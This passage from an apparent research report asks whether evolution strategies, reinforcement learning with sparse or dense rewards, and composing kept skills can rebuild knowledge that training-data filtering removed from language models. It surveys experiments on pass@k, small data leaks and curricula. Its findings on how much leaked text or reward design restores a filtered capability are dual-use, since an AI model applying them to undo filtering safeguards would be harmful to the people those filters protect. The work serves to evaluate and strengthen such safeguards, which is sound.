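If a model has a single weight, and two copies with noise of +1 and −1 earn rewards of 3 and 1, the mean reward is 2 and the standard deviation is 1. The normalized rewards Z are therefore +1 and −1. The sum is (+1)(+1) + (−1)(−1) = 2, and dividing by N = 2 gives 1, so the weight rises by α. If both copies had scored zero, the search would have had no difference to learn from. A search with a sparse reward therefore still needs at least one copy that succeeds.

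The method saves a lot of memory because it only runs the model and doesn't calculate gradients through it. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, made it about a hundred times faster for billion-parameter models with large populations by using a simpler form of noise. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) tests and refines this version on models of up to 14 billion parameters. Sarkar and colleagues also used it to pretrain language models from scratch. The searcher needs the text for pretraining, because the score measures how well the model predicts it.

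Qiu and colleagues used evolution strategies to fine-tune seven models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. They used only 30 copies of the model per round, whereas earlier work on much smaller networks had used 10,000 or more. On average, evolution strategies raised accuracy by 36.4 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for PPO and about 21 for GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods. The smallest model's accuracy rose from 0.1% to 14.4% with evolution strategies, but stayed at or below 0.5% with reinforcement learning.

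Later comparisons found a much smaller advantage for evolution strategies than that last result. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tested the same small model on Countdown and report 14.9% for evolution strategies, 14.8% for PPO and 13.0% for GRPO. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found evolution strategies within three to four points of GRPO on the two models tested. The original gap probably had more to do with how well reinforcement learning worked in that experiment than with any general limit on it. This makes the gap weaker evidence that evolution strategies can start from almost nothing, which would matter a great deal for filtered models.

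There is also reason to doubt that these gains are new abilities, since much of the improvement could come from making rare successes more common. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 32 attempts at each problem before and after training. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 7.5% of Countdown puzzles on a single attempt but 56.9% within 32. Qiu and colleagues had raised a model of the same type and size to only 37.3%, although the two set-ups differ.

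Across four models, Ba and colleagues found that evolution strategies raised the average success rate within 32 attempts by 0.1 to 1.8 points, while GRPO lowered it in three of the four. By this measure, evolution strategies preserved the range of problems a model could already solve better than GRPO did, but hardly extended it. The training runs were short and used mathematics, which the models had already been trained on, so a longer run on an unfamiliar subject might give different results.

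Gan and Isola dropped the repeated rounds. They made 5,000 noisy copies of a model, scored each on 200 examples, kept the best 50 and used a vote among their answers for new questions. This was competitive with reinforcement learning and evolution strategies. They conclude that many small changes to the weights of a large, well-pretrained model make it better at particular tasks. Without pretraining, the method's scores stayed near zero at every model size they tried.

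A small experiment with curves shows the same dependence on pretraining. Gan and Isola trained a network to continue several kinds of curve, including waves and straight lines, then searched for noisy copies of it that could continue a particular straight line. They found good copies near this network but none near an untrained one. Their three main cases did not include a network trained on every kind of curve except straight lines, which would be a closer parallel to filtering.

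Even for pretrained models, part of the improvement was superficial. On grade-school mathematics, 19.0 points of a 3-billion-parameter model's final accuracy came from questions that the original model had answered correctly but in the wrong format, and another 12.3 points came from questions it had answered incorrectly.

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) then reproduced most of these gains without changing the weights, in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*. They gave each candidate a fixed random preference for some tokens over others, kept the candidates that did best on a small test set and combined their answers by vote. On 500 mathematics problems, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for the same number of candidates made by adding noise to the weights. A random preference among tokens adds no mathematical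 knowledge, so the model must already have been able to find the correct answers. On strong models, ordinary sampling with a majority vote did about as well.

One of their results shows how a score can rise without any gain in ability. The task was to sort chemical reactions into ten types. Random token preferences gave higher accuracy than noisy weights (42.7% compared with 39.4%), but only because the models chose the most common type more often. When every type counted equally, random token preferences gave lower accuracy than noisy weights (26.7% compared with 29.7%).

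Dufour and colleagues tested a single round of selection, not hundreds of cumulative updates, and they do not rule out useful structure near the original weights. Repeated updates can move a model much farther. Ba and colleagues measured weight changes about 40 times as large as under GRPO, though most of the small changes had little effect on performance. Repeated updates may also harm other abilities. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* reports such losses, but Ba and colleagues found that other abilities mostly survived and attribute the earlier result to overfitting on a small training set.

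Scoring could be a bigger obstacle than computing. Gan and Isola's search required a million scored answers. A person who took five minutes to score each one would need more than nine years of nonstop work.

### Testing evolutionary search on a filtered model

None of these studies compared a filtered model with an otherwise identical unfiltered one, so they provide only indirect evidence about rebuilding a removed ability. Picbreeder's networks had no training data, while the language models had broad training that included mathematics and programming. A filtered model is in between, because its training data lacks one subject but includes nearly all the related material.

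The twin comparison proposed above for repeated sampling would also work here. Researchers could run the same search on the filtered and unfiltered models of O'Brien and colleagues, and compare how many scored answers each needed to reach a given level of performance on questions the scorer had never used. A second run with randomly shuffled scores would show how much of the improvement came from better formatting or extra attempts. For interactive evolution, they could train an image model without pictures of bicycles, ask volunteers to breed a bicycle picture with it, and count how many more choices they needed than volunteers using an unfiltered model.

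The result would probably depend on what the filter had removed. A skill often has weaker versions that a scorer can recognize and reward, so a search might improve it gradually. An arbitrary fact, such as a name or a date, usually has no such versions, so the search has to guess it all at once unless the scorer has access to the fact and can measure how close a guess is.

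## Reinforcement learning when correct answers are rare

Unlike best-of-n sampling, reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, so one success makes the next more likely. But the first success still has to come from ordinary sampling. If filtering has made correct answers very rare, training may run for a long time without producing one to learn from.

### One update, step by step

Much of the recent work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, often 8 or 16. A scorer gives each one a reward, usually 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. GRPO then compares each reward with the group's average by calculating

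Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄)/s,

where rᵢ is the reward of answer i, r̄ is the group's mean reward and s is its standard deviation. Researchers call Aᵢ the advantage of the answer. Finally, GRPO moves the weights a small step in the direction

Σ Aᵢ · ∇log π(yᵢ | x).

Here π(yᵢ | x) is the probability the model gives answer yᵢ on problem x, and ∇log π(yᵢ | x) is the direction of change in the weights that raises this probability fastest. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. Most versions also limit the size of each step, and some penalize the model for drifting far from its starting point.

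Suppose two of eight answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. But if all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

The same happens when all the answers are correct, but then there is little left to learn. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a group of G answers, each correct with probability p, gives a signal with probability 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G. This is highest when p is one half. When p is small, nearly all the groups that give no signal are complete failures, which have probability (1 − p)^G. *I-SDPO* (2026) gives an example with 16 answers per group and p = 0.1, where 18.5% of groups fail completely. At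 p = 0.005, about 92% do.

| Chance that an answer is correct | Groups in which all 16 answers fail | Average number of answers until the first success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.5% | 10 |
| 3.5% | 57% | 29 |
| 1% | 85% | 100 |
| 0.5% | 92% | 200 |
| 0.1% | 98.4% | 1,000 |
| One in a million | 99.998% | 1 million |

The last column is the same as for repeated sampling, whatever the group size. At a probability of 10^−15, reinforcement learning on that problem alone is as impractical as best-of-n. Once a correct answer appears, though, the update strongly reinforces it. One correct answer among 16 has an advantage of 3.87, compared with −0.26 for each wrong one. If the update raises p even slightly, the next success comes sooner on average.

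Even when every answer in a group is wrong, the model's chance of solving that problem can still change, because training on other problems updates the same weights. Those updates might help the model solve this problem, or they might make its rare correct answers even rarer.

### When every answer fails

Groups with equal scores are common. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics in groups of four answers and found that 69% of 800 logged groups gave no signal, including groups in which every answer was right. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) looked only at groups in which every answer was wrong and found that training checkpoints with a higher share of them tended to perform worse (a correlation of −0.86). This doesn't prove that the lost signal caused the poor performance, since a weaker model would get more groups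 entirely wrong anyway.

One remedy is to discard groups whose answers all receive the same reward and draw others. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes this and several related methods, including DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO that resamples in this way. Resampling saves computing time, but the model learns nothing about a discarded problem until it answers that problem correctly at least once.

Another remedy is to compare each reward with a fixed value instead of the group's mean, so that wrong answers get a negative advantage even when all of them are wrong. *Gradient Starvation* proves that, on average, the resulting updates from failed groups raise the model's chance of at least one success in a group. For very rare answers, though, the average hides a problem. The useful part of the update is proportional to the gradient of p, and

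∇p = p × (the average of ∇log π over correct answers).

The push toward correct answers therefore shrinks in proportion to p, while the random variation between updates does not. Making one wrong answer less likely gives the model almost no information about which of the many other answers is right.

*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) describes a more effective method, in which the model is given part of a reference solution and completes the rest. This is easier than solving the whole problem, so some attempts succeed and provide a training signal. But the method requires an existing solution, so using it on a filtered subject would mean importing knowledge from outside the model.

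### Does the training add ability?

Training can make a model better on a single attempt but worse over many. Suppose a model solves each of 100 problems on 4% of attempts before training. Afterward, it solves half of them on 50% of attempts and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 has risen from 4% to 25%, but its pass@128 has fallen from 99.5% to 50%, so the pass@k curves from before and after training cross.

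In April 2025, Yue and colleagues reported that base models overtook their trained versions in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning when both were given enough attempts. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer. On Minerva, a set of technical problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about nine percentage points more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In another experiment, training raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts. Six training algorithms gave much the same result.

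Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR surfaces reasoning the base model already had. They also found that the base model was quite likely to write the trained model's answers itself, although they checked this on only two problems. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions from a stronger one, raised pass@k at every k tested, so in this report's terms it imported something new.

*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tracked individual questions, giving models up to 16,384 attempts at each. One model, ProRL-1.5B-v2, solved 48 questions that its starting model had not, but failed 175 that its starting model had solved. Luck alone would have produced about equal gains and losses, so the imbalance is probably real. With one attempt per question on a graph-coloring task, an earlier version of the model scored 96%, up from 12% for its starting model, but both solved every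 question within 2,048 attempts. On three other tasks, the trained model still led at the largest number of attempts tested.

Wu and colleagues point out that a language model normally gives every possible answer some probability above zero. Strictly speaking, then, training can't make an impossible answer possible, but it can make one that would have taken a billion attempts appear in ten. In a search, that would be as good as a new ability. Researchers disagree about how often this happens.

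The losses seem to fall mainly on problems the base model rarely solves. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO. On competition mathematics, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, but pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%. Among problems the base model solved less than 10% of the time but could often solve within 256 attempts, pass@256 fell by 39 points. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the paper lists more lost problems in this category (654) than in all categories combined (201).

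Zhou attributes the losses to a lack of evidence. Rare correct answers seldom appear in a group of eight attempts, while updates from easier problems make the model favor its usual answers more strongly. When Zhou kept the model close to its original behavior on the risky problems, pass@256 rose to 73.0%, so the loss is avoidable. But neither method produced many correct answers on problems that the base model almost never solved. There may be many such problems for a filtered model.

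Two later studies support the view that RLVR mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems for which a small model's most likely answer was wrong before training and right afterward. Before training, the model could already solve all 29 within 64 attempts.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) combined a 4-billion-parameter base model with its trained version. The base model wrote the answer, but wherever the two models preferred different next tokens, the trained model's token was used instead. These replacements made up about 4% of the text but recovered 90.5% of the improvement in pass@1. Just making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, recovered 35%. The base model could evidently write most of a correct answer, but the experiment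 doesn't show that it could have found the other 4% by itself. Using the base model's own preferred token at the same places gave an accuracy of 14.7%, compared with 18.4% using the trained model's.

### Two replies from June 2026

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, argue that the crossing comes from the training that precedes reinforcement learning. They pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens and applied GRPO to copies saved along the way. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, GRPO raised pass@1 on grade-school mathematics from about 2% to 18%, and also raised pass@32. When they first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32.

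This could help explain the results of Wu and colleagues, whose main starting model had already learned from a stronger model's solutions. It explains Yue and colleagues' results less well, because their mathematics experiments applied reinforcement learning directly to base models. Bansal and colleagues also stopped at 32 attempts, while the crossings that Yue and colleagues found often came at tens or hundreds of attempts.

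Some runs also failed when they started from early copies with fewer than 10 billion tokens of pretraining, and the reported figures come from the successful runs. In one failed run, the model earned only the small reward for formatting its answer correctly. Sampling more answers per problem didn't raise the final performance. Groups of 5 and 64 answers ended at similar levels, although the larger groups needed fewer training examples.

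Reinforcement learning helped less on harder mathematics problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics to pretraining made the gains on these problems much larger, whereas a model four times the size gained no more from reinforcement learning than the original. The pretraining mix already contained 20% mathematics, so even the early copies had seen plenty of it. The benefit of adding mathematics suggests that filtering out text on a subject would make reinforcement learning on that subject less effective, though Bansal and colleagues did not test this directly.

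Cai and colleagues propose a way to extend a model's abilities beyond those of the base model. They give the model 256 attempts at each training problem to find those it rarely or never solves, fine-tune it on a teacher's solutions to 20 to 43 of these problems, and then apply GRPO. After three rounds, average pass@256 on competition problems was 9.8 points higher than for the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Of 538 test problems that the five base models had failed to solve in 256 attempts, the new models solved 226.

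Because the models also learned from a teacher's solutions, this is weak evidence about search with scores alone. A few dozen solutions can hardly contain the methods for 226 different problems, but they may have taught the models to set out long arguments better. Cai and colleagues did not test the teacher's solutions without the reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

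The starting scores are also suspiciously low. A model that DeepSeek had trained for reasoning solved only 15.2% of a standard set of 500 problems on its first attempt, which suggests that many of its answers were cut short or badly formatted. In addition, 256 failed attempts are consistent with a success rate of up to about 1.2%. At that rate, 18% of groups of 16 attempts would contain a correct answer.

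### Starting at 3.5%, 0.5% and zero

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, varied the models' starting probabilities, which most of these studies leave unchanged. In the main task, the models had to produce an exact 68-character line about a box of chocolates from the film *Forrest Gump*. The researchers used four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, each in three versions: one unmodified, one fine-tuned so that the line became more likely, and one fine-tuned so that it became almost impossible.

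The sparse reward gave credit only if the whole line appeared, with a deduction for extra text. The dense reward was based on edit distance, the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn the answer into the target. An answer missing only the last word would score 0.94 on the dense reward and 0 on the sparse one.

| Model | Before training | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
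|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, unmodified | 3.52% | 99.9% | Over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, unmodified | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, unmodified | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, unmodified | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| All four, after suppression | 0.00% | 0.00% | Did not learn the line |

The model that started at 3.5% made no visible progress for about 40 steps, then learned the line almost perfectly from the sparse reward. We would expect this pattern if each success makes the next more likely. The model that started at 0.5% reached only 10%. In groups of 16 attempts, about 44% of groups would contain a success at a 3.5% success rate, but only about 7% would at 0.5%. Clay and colleagues describe the second run as a complete failure, although the model's success rate rose twentyfold and might have risen further in a longer run.

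Dense reward raised the result for this model to 48.8%, but it didn't help any model that started at zero. These results support the claim that dense reward can make rare behavior common, which is narrower than Clay and colleagues' conclusion that a good enough dense reward can teach behavior with "vanishing support in the base model". Best-of-n would need about 200 attempts to find an answer that a model gives 0.48% of the time.

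Another experiment used a competition problem that involves counting the pairs of whole numbers from −100 to 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The expression factors into (4x − 3y)(3x + 2y), so the solutions lie on two lines, one with 51 pairs and the other with 67. Both lines include (0, 0), so the answer is 51 + 67 − 1 = 117. An unmodified model with 7 billion parameters got this right in 3.9% of attempts. Sparse reward raised that to 10.2% and dense reward to 92.2%.

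Training with sparse reward made much less progress here from a starting probability of 3.9% than it did on the quotation from 3.5%, so the starting probability doesn't determine the outcome by itself. The 3.9% figure is also imprecise, because it comes from five correct answers out of 128. Clay and colleagues trained and tested the model on the same single problem. They found that it combined partial steps into valid solutions unlike the one they had written, but they didn't check whether it could solve similar equations.

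After suppression, the model never gave the right answer under either reward, but its average score rose to about 0.6 with dense reward. A response scored exactly 0.6 if it completed all the listed steps without reaching the correct final answer, or if it answered 118, the result of counting (0, 0) twice. The model may therefore have learned nearly the whole solution while still avoiding the answer that fine-tuning had penalized.

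A filtered model would not have this aversion, which is one reason the suppressed models' failure may not predict how a filtered model would do. Glarou and Jaggi likewise found that adding suppression to filtering made a subject harder to relearn than filtering alone. But the suppressed models had trained on ordinary text and probably still stored much of the relevant knowledge, an advantage a filtered model would lack. The experiment can't show which of these opposing effects matters more.

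The unmodified 8-billion-parameter model that started at zero avoids the problem of suppression, but it isn't a good stand-in for a filtered model either. It had almost certainly seen such a famous line during pretraining but never produced it in response to the prompt, so its failure is mostly evidence about propensity. The twin comparison suggested for the other kinds of search would be more informative, with problems on which the filtered model's starting success rates range from a few percent down to nearly zero.

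A control run with random scores would matter here too, because rewarding answers at random can improve a model's mathematics. Clay and colleagues replicated this earlier finding by training a model specialized in mathematics on 100 mathematics problems. The model improved because the training reinforced what it already tended to do. The same kind of training lowered another model's score on grade-school mathematics from 86% to about 32%.

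### What the author of a reward must know

The dense rewards in these experiments contained the answers. A program needs the complete target to calculate edit distance, just as Dawkins's scorer needed the complete phrase. For the equation problem, a judge model with 32 billion parameters checked for five steps, including the subtraction of the double-counted pair. Whoever wrote the scoring rules knew the answer, how to reach it and the most likely mistake. They also gave later steps more credit than earlier ones, to keep the model from stopping at an easy partial score, and deducted points for going in circles.

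Rewards differ greatly in how much their authors must know.

| What the scorer checks | What its author must know |
|---|---|
| Similarity to a target text | The complete answer |
| Steps toward a solution | The main steps, and usually the answer |
| Match with a final answer | The answer, but not how to reach it |
| Whether the answer works | What a working answer has to do |

In the equation problem, someone who knew no algebra could still write the sparse reward, because a short program could try all 40,401 pairs and count those that satisfy the equation. Writing the dense reward, however, required algebra. If a filter had removed algebra from the model's training data, the dense reward's scores would put part of it back.

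A judge model trained on unfiltered text can also supply the missing knowledge, much as the expert chess network did for Hwang and colleagues. If the judge's training data was filtered in the same way, it may not be able to distinguish real progress from plausible mistakes.

Some dense rewards, such as a count of the software tests a program passes, need less knowledge than these. They can still be deceptive, but they are the greater concern for a developer who relies on filtering, because they guide the search without containing the solution.

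Many searchers who lack the removed knowledge could write only a sparse reward, so their results would depend heavily on how often the filtered model succeeds at the start. They might raise that rate by first training on easier problems whose answers they can check. The experiments of Clay and colleagues provide little evidence about how well this would work, because each run had only one target and no easier version to learn from.

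## Building a removed skill from parts that were kept

A data filter can remove every text about a skill and still leave the model with most of the simpler skills that make it up. This is the best case for feedback-driven search, which only has to combine skills the model already has.

Reinforcement learning can build a removed skill from parts that were kept, sometimes with little training. But the model must occasionally succeed at the whole task for this to work, and reasoning alone can't supply a missing fact.

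### Learning f(g(x)) from f and g

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 functions that alter strings of letters and gave them meaningless names, to control exactly which parts a model had learned. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighboring letters, turning "tihess" into "tihes". The function's name doesn't describe what it does, so a model can learn this only from training.

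In the first stage of training, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters solved single-function problems with the function definitions in the prompt. The team kept its correct answers, deleted the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of these examples, so it had to memorize what each function does. In the second stage, the prompts gave only the functions' names, and the model had to apply one function to the output of another. It earned a reward only if the final string was correct. The test problems combined functions that the second stage had left out.

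| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near zero |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers to two-function problems | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on problems that chain two functions also raised accuracy on problems that chain four, from 1% to about 15%. The model had never practiced chains of three or four, so it must have learned something general about chaining functions.

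Yue and colleagues found that base models often catch up with their trained versions when both get enough attempts. Yuan and colleagues saw this on easy problems but not on hard ones. On chains of five functions, the trained model's lead over its starting model grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. They suspect that earlier studies mostly used problems the base models could already solve, which left little to learn.

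The skill also carried over to the number puzzle Countdown. A model that had practiced the simplest Countdown puzzles solved 17% of three-number puzzles. After reinforcement learning on string functions alone, including two-function problems, it solved 35%. Someone with a filtered model might likewise train it to combine skills on a harmless subject, where answers are easy to check, and thereby improve it on the filtered subject. But a model with the string training and no Countdown practice failed completely.

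The skill may not have been entirely new, because Llama had already been trained on a lot of computer code, which is full of nested functions. The first stage then gave it more than 100,000 single-function examples, which may have taught it to stop after one function. Before the second stage, more than half of its answers to three-function problems ignored the nesting altogether. Reinforcement learning may therefore have partly restored a habit that fine-tuning had suppressed. The complete failure on Countdown also looks like a side effect of fine-tuning, since Llama could surely add and subtract beforehand.

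### Learning the parts before the whole

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, used invented biographies to separate two component skills: recalling facts from training and using new facts in the prompt. The composite questions required both. For instance, a prompt might name a company's new chief editor, and the model would have to remember who that editor's business partner was.

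Researchers trained one model with 1.5 billion parameters on the two skills separately and another directly on composite questions. They then trained both models on composite questions with reinforcement learning. The hardest test used kinds of relationship that appeared in none of the training questions. On this test, the model that had first learned the skills separately improved from 22% to 51%, while the other improved from 26% to 33%. Across three repeated runs, their final scores averaged 49% and 32%, respectively. Models that had learned only one of the two skills improved much less.

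Cheng and colleagues call mastery of the parts a strict prerequisite for building the composite skill. Mastering the parts clearly helped a great deal, but the parts-first model was already right 22% of the time, so reinforcement learning had plenty of correct answers to reinforce. Ordinary fine-tuning on a mixture of component and composite questions also reached 43% on the hardest test. The more worrying result for a developer is that 50 composite questions were enough to improve the parts-first model significantly with either kind of training.

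Both experiments started from models whose pretraining data was largely unknown. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* by pretraining a network entirely on chains of symbol-replacement rules. When rewarded only for correct final answers, the network learned to solve new problems that the pretrained version rarely solved even with far more attempts. This result depended both on exposure to the individual rules and on how pretraining had organized them.

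### When a model has the parts but never combines them

Other researchers have found that reinforcement learning fails to combine skills a model already has. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on pairs of mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each skill, but almost always failed on problems that required both. The training had never rewarded combining them, and training on single functions failed in much the same way in Yuan and colleagues' experiment. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) recommends training on composite tasks, which also improves the individual skills.

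Rewarding combinations isn't always enough either. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models on chains of three to five small algebra problems. Reinforcement learning improved a model's ability to solve these chains if the model had already seen worked examples of two-problem chains. Without those examples it didn't help, even though the model could solve the individual problems. The paper notes the tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. A likely explanation is that Yuan and colleagues started with chains of two, which their model sometimes got right, whereas chains of three to five may have been too hard for the model to ever solve.

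*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) found the same pattern with chains of four string functions. Direct reinforcement learning stayed below 3% accuracy after 80 million tokens of training. A warm-up on composite examples raised accuracy to 40–48%, depending on the functions, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 50–61%, with half as many tokens in total.

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tries to predict such outcomes from two measurements made before training. The first is how often the model produces a complete solution within a practical number of attempts. The second is how reliably it performs each part when someone tells it which step to take and supplies the intermediate result. The overall score for the parts is that of the least reliable one, because a single unreliable part can spoil the whole solution. The two measurements define three regimes.

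| Regime | Component skills | Complete solutions | What to expect from reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Reliable | Common enough to sample | Makes existing solutions more frequent |
| Composition-limited | Reliable | Very rare | Works only if training turns up some successes |
| Acquisition-limited | At least one missing or unreliable | Very rare | Usually fails until the model gets the missing part |

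To test this, Qu used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 52814 gives 28145 and then 58145. Each problem required two to four operations, including both F and G, and only a completely correct solution earned a reward. The table shows accuracy before and after reinforcement learning.

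| What the model had learned | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, plus 100 mixed examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, plus 300 mixed examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |
| F, plus 300 mixed examples | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |

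All three models performed F and G almost perfectly after learning them separately, yet two of them gained nothing from reinforcement learning. Those two produced no complete solutions, so every group of their attempts scored zero and gave no training signal. A hundred mixed examples were enough for reinforcement learning to start improving them.

Gemma was the exception. It had also failed all 9,600 attempts on the test problems, but Qu found that it had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. That is roughly one success in 20,000 attempts, too few to expect even one on the test problems. Clay and colleagues trained a model that started at about one success in 200, and it reached only 10%. But they trained it on a single target, while Gemma's problems all used the same two operations, so a success on one could help with the rest. An evaluator who sees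 no successes in thousands of attempts therefore can't rule out that reinforcement learning would work.

Testing component skills separately can also mislead an evaluator into concluding that a filtered model lacks a skill it has. The models in the last row were trained on G only inside mixed examples. They scored at most 1% when asked to perform G alone, but they used it correctly in some complete solutions. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't establish whether measuring the parts predicts anything beyond what the rate of complete solutions already predicts.

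### Working up from easier problems

A searcher who never succeeds at a hard task can start with an easier one. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained models with 100 million parameters on arithmetic word problems that took 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could occasionally solve, also improved their results on problems with 15 to 20. When reinforcement learning started with problems of 17 to 20 operations, rewards soon stopped rising. The researchers suggest retesting the model repeatedly and moving on to problems it has just begun to solve.

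Much larger models also make this kind of progress. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined ordinary mathematics problems so that the answer to one became an input to the next. A model with 4 billion parameters solved 69% of three-problem chains after training on pairs, compared with 40% after training on single problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the figures were 78% and 58%. These models had already learned a lot of mathematics, so the result doesn't show how well the approach would work on a subject missing from pretraining.

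Some combinations are also harder to learn than others. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that models learned Countdown solutions that split the calculation evenly, such as (a + b) × (c − d), before long nested ones. The models had lasting trouble with solutions nested mostly on the right, such as a − (b × (c + d)).

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found a more basic limit in a model that wrote programs to simulate moving objects. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 60–70% of problems that combined familiar features in new ways, up from almost none, but it stayed near zero on problems with a qualitatively new kind of motion. The paper suggests that combining features is easier than inventing a new step because it mostly means merging existing code. If a removed skill depends on an unusual idea, having all the ordinary parts may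 not help a model much in rebuilding it.

### How much exposure is enough

Real filters miss some material, so a filtered model may have seen a little of the removed subject. Zhang and colleagues tested how much a little exposure helps. They wrote arithmetic problems in two settings, animals in zoos and teachers in schools. The same calculation could appear in either setting, with different words and quantities.

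Each model was pretrained on 10 billion tokens, nearly all of them from zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations. School problems made up 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the text and never had more than two operations. The models were then trained with reinforcement learning on about 200,000 problems, half zoo and half school, with up to 20 operations. In the final test, each model had 128 attempts per problem, and an answer counted as correct only if every step was right.

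With 0% or 0.1% exposure to school problems in pretraining, the models did not learn to solve them. With 1%, they improved greatly, even on problems with 20 operations, although they had seen only the simplest school problems in pretraining. The largest gain was about 60 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning needs "seeds" from pretraining but can build a great deal from simple ones.

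If this holds for real filters, the effect of a leak may depend on whether the amount leaked passes a threshold. Removing 90% of a subject could make little difference if the remaining tenth is enough to build on, while removing slightly more could make reinforcement learning fail. A filter that catches advanced papers but misses introductory material might also protect less than developers would expect from its recall. Developers often want to keep introductory material because it has harmless uses.

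But the 1% figure is not a safe limit for real filters. Zhang and colleagues tested nothing between 0.1% and 1%, and the threshold varied in their other experiments. When the school problems in pretraining covered the full range of 2 to 20 operations, 0.1% was enough for substantial transfer, even when reinforcement learning used only zoo problems. When pretraining contained 1% simple school problems, the models hardly improved on school problems if these made up 1% or less of the reinforcement learning data, but gained more than 76 points if they made up 10%.

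It is also unclear whether to measure a model's exposure as a share of its training text or as a number of tokens. If text on a removed subject made up 1% of the 550 billion tokens O'Brien and colleagues used, and a filter caught 98% of that text, about 110 million tokens would get through. That is slightly more than the 100 million tokens that were enough in the school experiment, but it is only 0.02% of the corpus, well below the 0.1% that was not enough.

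The models were also tiny and had read only these word problems, so with no school problems in pretraining, school vocabulary was completely unfamiliar to them. A filtered commercial model would know nearly all the words of a removed subject from neighboring subjects, so it might need much less exposure. On the other hand, the two settings used the same arithmetic. A real subject may have its own methods, which a model might need more exposure to learn. The experiment is good evidence that a small leak can matter a lot, but a developer can't use it to determine how small a leak has to be to be safe.

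### Derivable procedures and arbitrary facts

A model's ability to rebuild something without outside help depends on whether the material that the filter kept determines the answer. Derivable knowledge follows from what the model still knows. For example, someone who has forgotten the quadratic formula can work it out again from basic algebra. Arbitrary knowledge, such as a person's date of birth or how a knight moves in chess, could have been different without contradicting anything the model still knows.

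The conditional entropy H(Z | K) measures how uncertain an ideal reasoner with all the kept material K would still be about the removed knowledge Z. If Z can be derived from K, H(Z | K) is zero and the only obstacle is the amount of reasoning required. If it is h bits, those bits have to come from outside K, and each right-or-wrong score provides at most one.

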